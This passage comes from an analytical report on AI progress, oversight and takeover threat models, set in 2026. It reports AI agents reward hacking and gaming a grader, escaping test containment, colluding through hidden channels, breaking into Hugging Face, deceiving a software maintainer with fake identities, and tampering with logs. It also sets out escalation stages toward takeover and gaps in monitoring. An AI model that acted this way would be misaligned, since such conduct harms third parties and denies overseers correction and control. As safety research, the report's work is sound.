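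The estimate is very uncertain, since different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Adding other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, but METR offered other explanations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a short news report, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

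Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore partly check the estimate of the pace, but they must largely trust METR's judgment about the cause. The redactions show that Anthropic thinks it knows things that would help its rivals catch up.

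Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace would imply. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A model's overall capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up.
2. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If they used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total, and if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
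3. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a simple economic model in which labor and experiment compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of each. Making progress two to three times as fast with the same chips then takes four to nine times as much labor.
4. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labor still. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speedup of researchers. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelvefold.

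Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside, which hiring probably couldn't achieve. If so, a rival would need AI of similar quality to catch up. But the estimate rests on a simple model and a starting figure that could be far off, and informal reports from staff are weak evidence for it.

One reason for caution is that agents may manage much shorter tasks in practice than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the projected task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI had measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's real task length also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. The comparison undercuts forecasts that extend benchmark trends to everyday work. It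 is less of a challenge to METR's finding, which covers only well-defined tasks and depends on models having sped up, regardless of the length of the tasks they can do alone.

### Could progress in software run away?

If AI takes over AI research entirely, each software improvement might speed up the next, even with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the case that this could happen. The paper, published by the Oxford research group Forethought, focuses on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when total research effort to date doubles. Better software raises research effort by providing more and better AI researchers, but the returns on that effort fall as the easy ideas are used up. Each doubling of software quality comes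 faster than the one before if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1.

Small differences in r matter a lot. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes three months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last, and ten doublings take about 19 months. At r = 0.8, each takes about 19 percent more time, and ten take about six years. Eth and Davidson concluded from past data that the feedback could well outweigh diminishing returns, but the data are sparse and consistent with r above or below 1.

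In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. Even in the milder case, a leader with a six-month head start could make more than a year and a half's worth of ordinary progress before its nearest rival began its own explosion.

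The main objection is that research needs experiments and experiments need chips. If new ideas can't readily replace experiments, a million extra AI researchers waiting for the same chips would add little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In their basic model, labor could readily substitute for compute, which would allow an explosion. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing ever more compute, substitution almost disappeared, which would prevent one. Both models were reasonable readings of the same small data set, so the test didn't settle the question. Davidson replies that plentiful AI researchers could choose experiments better, run smaller ones and get more out of each chip.

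The 2026 evidence moves the debate somewhat toward Davidson's side. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), points out that Anthropic redacted its bottleneck analysis, so outsiders cannot judge it. A doubled pace is also far from an explosion, because it came while people were directing the research and the stock of chips was growing. It shows that AI can help a great deal before compute becomes the limit, but it does not show where that limit is.

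Who gets the speedup matters for the optimists' first premise. OpenAI and Anthropic both report large gains from using AI in their research, which has so far kept them close to each other. But if r is above 1, an initial lead of a few months could grow quickly, leaving less time for the forces that closed earlier gaps to work.

### What a register would reveal about a widening lead

A register would show some warning signs of such a lead. Under McKernon and colleagues' design, officials could compare developers' filings to see whether one developer's training runs or total computing capacity were growing much faster than its rivals'.

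But officials would not see improvements in algorithms. Two models trained with 10²⁶ operations can differ greatly in ability if one developer has found a more efficient method, and a software explosion would create that kind of advantage. Compute totals can also hide changes in how the chips are used. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, the compute used to train Astra-class models by trial and error fell by 59 percent, but other models used about 85 percent of the freed compute, so the total barely changed.

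Models that stay in-house would be missing from the registry, since developers file just before public release. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, the model it restricted in April because of its hacking ability, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration clear. If developers had to file before training, officials would at least know that those models existed, though such early filings could not show how capable the models turned out to be.

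Officials would also depend on how a developer chose to describe its progress. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of pace due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

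A register could require developers to disclose more. OpenAI wants the law to require developers, including OpenAI, to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. Such a filing could include the scores of unreleased models, the share of research that agents do and the compute the developer uses for its own research. Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence, that it might help rivals, would be weaker if only cleared officials could read the filing. Someone would still have to check the numbers, and checking at Anthropic took METR's staff 11 weeks inside the company.

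## How fast could a rogue AI escalate, and would anyone notice in time?

The optimists' second premise is that a rogue AI would escalate slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Escalation is its progress from first misconduct to harm that nobody can undo. It has roughly five stages, though a system could skip some or go through them in a different order:

- The system leaves the environment its developer set up for it, for example by reaching the internet during a test that should keep it offline.
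- It gains money and compute through fraud, theft or paid work.
- It spreads, either by copying itself to machines its developer doesn't control or by drawing other AI systems into what it is doing.
- It gains influence over people, who may believe it, fear it, take its money or depend on it.
- It does irreversible harm, such as releasing a dangerous germ or disabling everyone who could shut it down.

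People can reverse the early stages by ending a test, wiping a server or changing a stolen password. Once copies of the AI are running on thousands of machines in many countries, no single person or company can stop them all. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, sorts cases into the broader categories of deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. No reported case has come near strict loss of control.

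### A slow takeover and a sudden attack

In a slow escalation, nothing looks wrong for a long time. A developer releases a system that hides its aims, and companies, governments and perhaps armies build it into their work because it is useful. It gains control of money, factories and robots through ordinary business. When it is strong enough, it strikes everywhere at once, perhaps with an engineered disease or a large robotic force, and disables the people who could organize resistance.

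In the sudden version, the system attacks early, from inside the laboratory or soon after escaping. It may be far better than people at hacking but only about as good at long-term planning. Developers replace their models every few months, so a system with aims of its own may have little time to act. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that such a model might have to act as soon as it had any chance of winning. It could attack power grids and banks, try to get someone to make a known pathogen, or extort money and help while everyone else dealt with the chaos.

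A rogue AI could escalate suddenly even when its odds are poor, because a system that expects deletion loses little by trying. It could also overestimate its chances. Some people doubt that escalation would be sudden, because they think a capable system would see that its odds were poor and wait for better ones.

Officials could hardly miss a sudden attack, but they would have to respond very fast. Slow accumulation would give them plenty of time, but there may be no misconduct to notice, and they may have no grounds to act if the system breaks no law. A register would list either system correctly without revealing the danger.

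METR examined the spreading stage in its 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The scenario begins when a model's weights get out, for example through theft. Copies of the model then earn money and spend it on chips to run more copies. METR estimated that 5 percent of the revenue from one kind of email fraud, in which criminals pose as a company's executives or suppliers, would be hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, and it thought the authorities would struggle to shut down agents that hid well. Even so, METR decided not to prioritize this threat.

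Since then researchers have paid more attention to what could happen inside the developers themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a May 2026 study of whether AIs could start "rogue deployments", in which they run on an AI company's own computers without its approval. An AI that started one would not have to steal its weights or earn money for chips, because its developer already supplies both. 80,000 Hours suggests that AIs might start one because training rewards them for convincing people that they have solved a problem, by whatever means. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, in elaborate ways that METR thinks people would not consider.

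### Response time against escalation time

The optimists' condition can be written as an inequality:

N + D + A < H

N is the time from the first misconduct until somebody notices it, D is the time that person or an authority takes to decide on a response, and A is the time the response takes to work. H is the time from the first misconduct until the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose 100 copies of a rogue system are running on machines outside its developer's control, and nobody could remove them all once there were 100,000. That thousandfold growth takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so H is about ten weeks if the population doubles every week and about ten days if it doubles every day.

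Late detection uses up most of that time. If people first notice at 10,000 copies, only 3.3 doublings remain, which take 23 days if the copies double weekly and a little over three days if they double daily.

The table compares this growth with two kinds of reporting. In McKernon and colleagues' design, developers check their registry entries twice a year, so if problems start at random times, the next check comes three months later on average. According to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days.

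| What officials are waiting for | Copies by then, doubling weekly | Copies by then, doubling daily |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report due in 2 days | 120 | 400 |
| Incident report due in 15 days | 440 | 3.3 million |
| Next half-yearly filing, three months away | 820,000 | More than the world's chips could run |

A filing arrives too late whether growth is weekly or daily. An incident report arrives in time if growth is weekly, and one sent under the shorter deadline arrives in time even if growth is daily. But the deadline does not shorten N, because it starts running only when the developer learns of the incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that emergency responders may need the information within hours or even minutes.

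Real growth would probably be slower than the daily rate, at least after the first few days. If each copy needed one high-end chip, 100,000 copies would need about as many chips as a frontier training run. A rogue system seems unlikely to get that many in ten days without a cloud company or chip seller noticing. But a few hundred agents that are very good at hacking could do lasting damage without spreading at all.

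### The agents at OpenAI

Until 2026 nobody had real cases to apply the inequality to. The best documented case took place at OpenAI between May and July. It involved ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through its security flaws. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, each a separate instance of a model with its own task and isolated virtual computer. It ran them without some of the safeguards in its commercial products to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

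Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents were not supposed to discuss anything, but they found one another through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, by leaving notes in its files and later in its folder names. The server had its own internet connection, and the agents found ways to make it pass on their requests.

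The dates below come from OpenAI's summary and its longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet use |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator rights on the server | An alert reached on-call staff, who traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue |
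| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic crashed the server | Staff found the break-in, took the server offline and closed the known holes. Testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents built a new message board and got back online | Nothing |
| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face began its own response, and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
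| July 19–20 | Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and discover its link to Hugging Face |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, focused on the part of this from July 7 to July 13. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks, choosing ones that were nearly out of time.

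The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated grader would also check how they had found them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers less than three days after the first message on July 8, while OpenAI's alert came eleven days after that message. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours, and about 700 were involved in the attack by the afternoon of July 11. That is nearly four doublings in under three days, faster than the daily doubling in the illustration. The number grew because OpenAI kept launching new batches for the test and the new agents found the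 board and joined in, not because the agents were copying themselves.

Staff took even longer to decide what to do than to notice the problem. They had good evidence on June 27 but let the test continue. When other staff investigated the crash on July 5, the leaders of the response didn't realize that agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. A year before, Somani, Friedman and colleagues had argued in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that comprehensive emergency protocols would reduce the risk from such failures.

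The response took between a day and ten days, depending on which step counts as the end. On July 20 staff blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by July 23, then found one more version still running and shut that down on July 29.

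Wijk and colleagues found that activity in the attack on Hugging Face fell sharply by the morning of July 12, because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the researchers identified, and the break-in was producing little that helped with the grader. Hugging Face had also replaced some of the stolen credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

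Outsiders can confirm only part of this. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company could redact what they published, but they wrote that they had noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the evidence about who noticed what, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

A register would have done very little here. Under McKernon and colleagues' design, the research model would never have appeared on it, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Filings include an emergency contact, which might have led to an earlier call, since Hugging Face's own investigation turned up OpenAI's server name. But Hugging Face could have found OpenAI without a government database.

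### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. In late July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents targeted real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

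In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

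On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. A human maintainer had already rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In this case, N was up to three days, and D and A together took about an hour.

An agent worked unwatched for three days, a long time at an institute that exists to find this kind of behavior. AISI acknowledged that it had no real-time monitoring of the test and that the outcome in several cases had depended on human vigilance alone. It had also given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters, so no agent had to escape containment.

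A register would not have helped, because it covers developers and AISI only tests models. Even a perfect entry from Anthropic for Mythos 5 would not have described how someone else planned to use the model. An incident-reporting rule limited to developers could also miss such a case, unless the tester told the developer.

### Incidents that users and outsiders found

The Loss of Control Observatory gathers cases from everyday use of AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the centre describe its method. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded irrelevant posts, then a stronger model read any screenshots and scored each remaining post out of 9. A score of 5 meant that the post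 gave clear evidence of deception or disobedience and that a mundane explanation was less likely. The researchers then merged posts about the same event.

Screening 3.4 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 yielded 698 incidents. Incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7 times. This suggests that the increase reflects more than extra talk about AI, but it could still come largely from people using more agents, which can't be measured from the posts. Most of the incidents were also minor or thinly documented, with 516 of the 698 scoring exactly 5 and none scoring 9.

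The only 8 went to an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him, which he noticed because he was the target. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no request for anything like that.

The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). This figure can't be added to the earlier series because the February–March figure was already 319, so either the count dropped in the spring or the Observatory changed how it counts. Eastern Eye (2026) reported over 1,600 cases so far that year, most of them posted by software developers. The Observatory considers this an undercount, since it includes only cases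 that someone notices, recognizes as important and posts about on X.

In one of the July cases, an agent moved its user to the front of a gym's waiting list by removing another member, without telling the user. The agent apologized afterward but couldn't restore the other member's place, so a very small harm had become irreversible before anyone noticed.

Outsiders have also found larger incidents. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) reports that a researcher found in September that a swarm of agents, at least two of them from OpenAI, had broken into several organizations, including a government agency. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed attacks by their own systems on unsuspecting companies, according to Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026).

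A register could help a little with cases like these by letting officials see which products use a model that has misbehaved elsewhere, but nobody would look up the entry until a victim had complained.

### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines but is likely to obscure what matters. This is a good argument. The agents at OpenAI were pursuing a test score, the sort of thing their training had rewarded. People set them tasks that may have been impossible, left a shared server within reach and let the test continue after an alert. Calling the agents rogue draws attention away from those decisions, which a company might prefer.

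It is also debatable whether they meet the definition used here, which requires a system to pursue ends its developer did not intend and to resist correction. The developer certainly did not intend the attack on Hugging Face, but the evidence of resistance is weaker. After staff closed one route to the internet, agents found another, but that looks more like persistence with the task than resistance to correction. The agent in AISI's test that covered its tracks when challenged comes closer to resisting correction.

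Even that agent may not have known its targets were real. AISI could not be certain how far the agent had treated the exercise as fiction, and called the evidence mixed. If the agent thought it was in a simulation, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

Whether the word "rogue" fits matters less for timing. An agent that breaks into servers to improve its score leaves the owners as much time to respond as one that does it to seize power. Motive does affect what the agent does next. The agents at OpenAI left Hugging Face alone once it was no longer useful for their tests, but a system trying to keep control of the servers would have had no reason to stop.

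### Whether the warning comes early enough

Optimists can fairly point out that none of these incidents ended in catastrophe. The agents wrote their plans in plain language, in messages and reasoning that investigators could read afterward. The worst cases took place in tests with the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI estimates that its commercial setup can cut the rate of such break-ins more than a hundredfold, and that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs it checked. Both organizations have changed their practices. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and staff should then pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If N and D together took an hour, the inequality would hold even for a population of agents that doubled every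 day.

The incidents seem unlikely to have been publicity stunts to show off powerful models, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI sells no models, and Hugging Face reported its break-in before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

But the safeguards that would have caught the agents were not running where the agents were. The incidents finally came to light through a crashed server, odd account activity, traffic through Tor, and victims who looked into their own losses. These are ordinary security signals, and a more careful agent could avoid some of them. A monitor's 30 minutes also begin only once it sees an action. METR tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and reported in October that the system had significant gaps.

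Agents may also get better at hiding their actions. About a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of what they had done, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both agree that the agents were trying to fool the automated grader and not people, but a system that was trying to fool people would already have the basic technique.

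The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they exclude the ones nobody noticed. Even a noticed incident can stay private. Techdirt describes a case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to cooperate on their tasks. On May 26 they began making edits under a copy of an administrator's name, with one letter swapped for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this months before the public learned of it in September. Until then, the website's owner and every other company with a similar weakness were relying on OpenAI to decide whether to warn them.

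In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. People did have time to react in 2026, but mostly because H was very long. The agents had no aim beyond a test score and did little damage that people couldn't repair. N was eleven days in the most serious case. If equally fast agents had pursued a goal that required lasting harm, eleven days would probably have been too long.

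## Can defenders with AI stop attackers with AI?

Noticing an attack in time helps only if somebody can then stop it. The optimists' third premise is that defenders can stop an attack as long as their AI is about as good as the attacker's. This has to be true for attacks by criminals and hostile states as well as by rogue AI.

The premise that defenders with AI can stop attackers with AI is a claim about the offense-defense balance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) informally defines this balance as the relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks. One way to measure it is to compare spending. If an army must spend $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favor. The ratio depends on what the attacker wants, how the two sides fight and who they are, so there is no single balance for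 AI.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side is ahead, because the goal is to push the balance toward defense either way. That is good advice for engineers, but a government that lets developers release whatever they like and relies on defenders to deal with the results needs to know whether the defenders will win.

Defense is easier in some fields than in others, partly because some targets are easier to repair. A software company that learns of a flaw can write a fix and send it to every customer over the internet. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, since software flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of them can respond. An army gets no similar benefit from publishing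 the location of its land mines, because it has little to learn from outsiders.

### When both sides invest more

AI tools act much like extra staff, since a team that finds flaws ten times as fast can do the work of a team ten times its size. If attackers and defenders both get such tools, their efforts grow together. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that this growth tends to favor attackers at first and defenders later.

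They illustrate the idea with a border wall. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it.

Software flaws follow a similar pattern. A zero day is a flaw that the people who make and use the software don't know about. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defenders separately find D. The chance that the defenders have missed any particular flaw is 1 − D/N, so the attacker ends up with this many zero days on average:

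S = A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws when both sides put in the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker ends up with |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds is a zero day. With enough effort on both sides, the defenders find almost every flaw and leave the attacker little to exploit. If the defenders always find twice as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker never has more than 12.5 zero days.

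The model leaves out the flaws that programmers keep adding. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if their tools find most flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help the defenders.

The formula also counts every flaw that defenders find as fixed. If they fix only a share f of what they find, then S = A × (1 − f × D/N). With equal effort, S stops growing only when each side has found N/(2f) flaws. If f is below one half, this exceeds N, so S keeps growing until both sides have found every flaw. Suppose each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws. If the defenders fix all of theirs, the attacker has 9 zero days. If they fix 12 percent, the attacker has about 80 usable flaws, most of which the defenders know about but haven't fixed.

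*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related point about organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defense, since an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

### The tools that ended up helping defenders

Optimists have a good precedent in earlier bug-finding tools. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software has for years been better than people at finding many kinds of flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would trigger a flaw. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, and governments did not restrict them. They still became mainly defensive tools, because security teams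 paid for most of their development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage in the internet's early years, when teenagers could take down major shopping sites and search engines. They think government action might have reduced the harm then. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

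The precedent may not carry over completely. A fuzzer finds crashes, but turning a crash into a working attack, or exploit, used to take an expert. Many attackers were not experts, so a flaw could often stay open without much harm. Advanced AI models can write exploits as well as find flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That combination is bad for defenders, who benefit mostly from finding flaws early, while attackers benefit from every flaw they can exploit before someone fixes it.

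### Project Glasswing and the shortage of fixes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give defenders a head start. The company let about 50 partners that build or maintain important software use Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws, and it scanned open-source projects itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

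By October, Anthropic's reported total had grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, plus 5,500 from its open-source scans, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times larger, because only some partners had answered its survey.

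Fixes have come much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. The table compares figures from May with those on the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated in November. Coopersmith (2026) passed on some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
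|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known fix | 6 percent | 12 percent |

In May Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also admitted that it was adding to an already overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly. The 90-day period no longer explains much, because it had ended by late August for every flaw reported by May 22. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those flaws, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no known fix in November.

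Outsiders have found other problems with the figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and Poireault (2026) reported that lower number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check its count against the ledger. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details.

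Some of the flaws also matter less than the totals suggest. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws both had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. These findings make the backlog look less dangerous, but they are weak evidence of what will happen when more attackers have tools like Mythos.

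VulnCheck also reports that Anthropic's ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waited, the more likely somebody else was to find it first. Some of the duplicates may be Claude's own repeats. If many are separate discoveries, other people are finding the same flaws, which supports Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about overlap. That overlap helps defenders if they fix the flaws first, but attackers can probably find any that are left unfixed.

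Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used it to repair over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually need a volunteer. So a lack of money and staff explains at least part of the shortage of fixes, and governments or large software users could provide more of both. AI can write many of the fixes, but The Hacker News notes that they can introduce new flaws, so people still have to review them.

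### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency saw faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks, but no new kinds. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

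Optimists can take some comfort from this, since the attackers had not found a way around ordinary defenses. But those defenses were available to the victims before the attacks. Even if defenders can get AI as good as the attackers', many hospitals and small firms have neither the staff nor the budget to use it. Cheaper attacks also make it worth attacking small targets that used to be too much trouble. Most of Anthropic's advice to defenders in May was old, such as installing updates quickly and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

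### Why biology is harder

Biology is widely thought to favor attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that concluded attackers already have the advantage and that AI might increase it. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders must design, test and manufacture a vaccine, then give it to people one at a time. They can't distribute it remotely like a software update.

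*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop. If so, a world with many rival developers could be dangerous even if defenders' AI is as good as attackers' AI, or better.

Defenders can do more by working on the steps that an attacker can't carry out on a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard these without controlling AI development. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are ordering. This screening works whether an attacker learned from an AI or a textbook, but an attacker can get around it by finding one supplier that doesn't check.

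Early detection helps after screening has failed. If infections double every five days, noticing an outbreak 20 days sooner lets the response start with a sixteenth as many infected people. In terms of the wall example, the masks and air filters in Buterin's imagined pandemic cover the whole border, as do drugs that work against many viruses, while a separate vaccine for each possible disease leaves most of it open. A register of AI developers contributes almost nothing to early detection or to these broad defenses.

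### Critics who expect the defenders to lose

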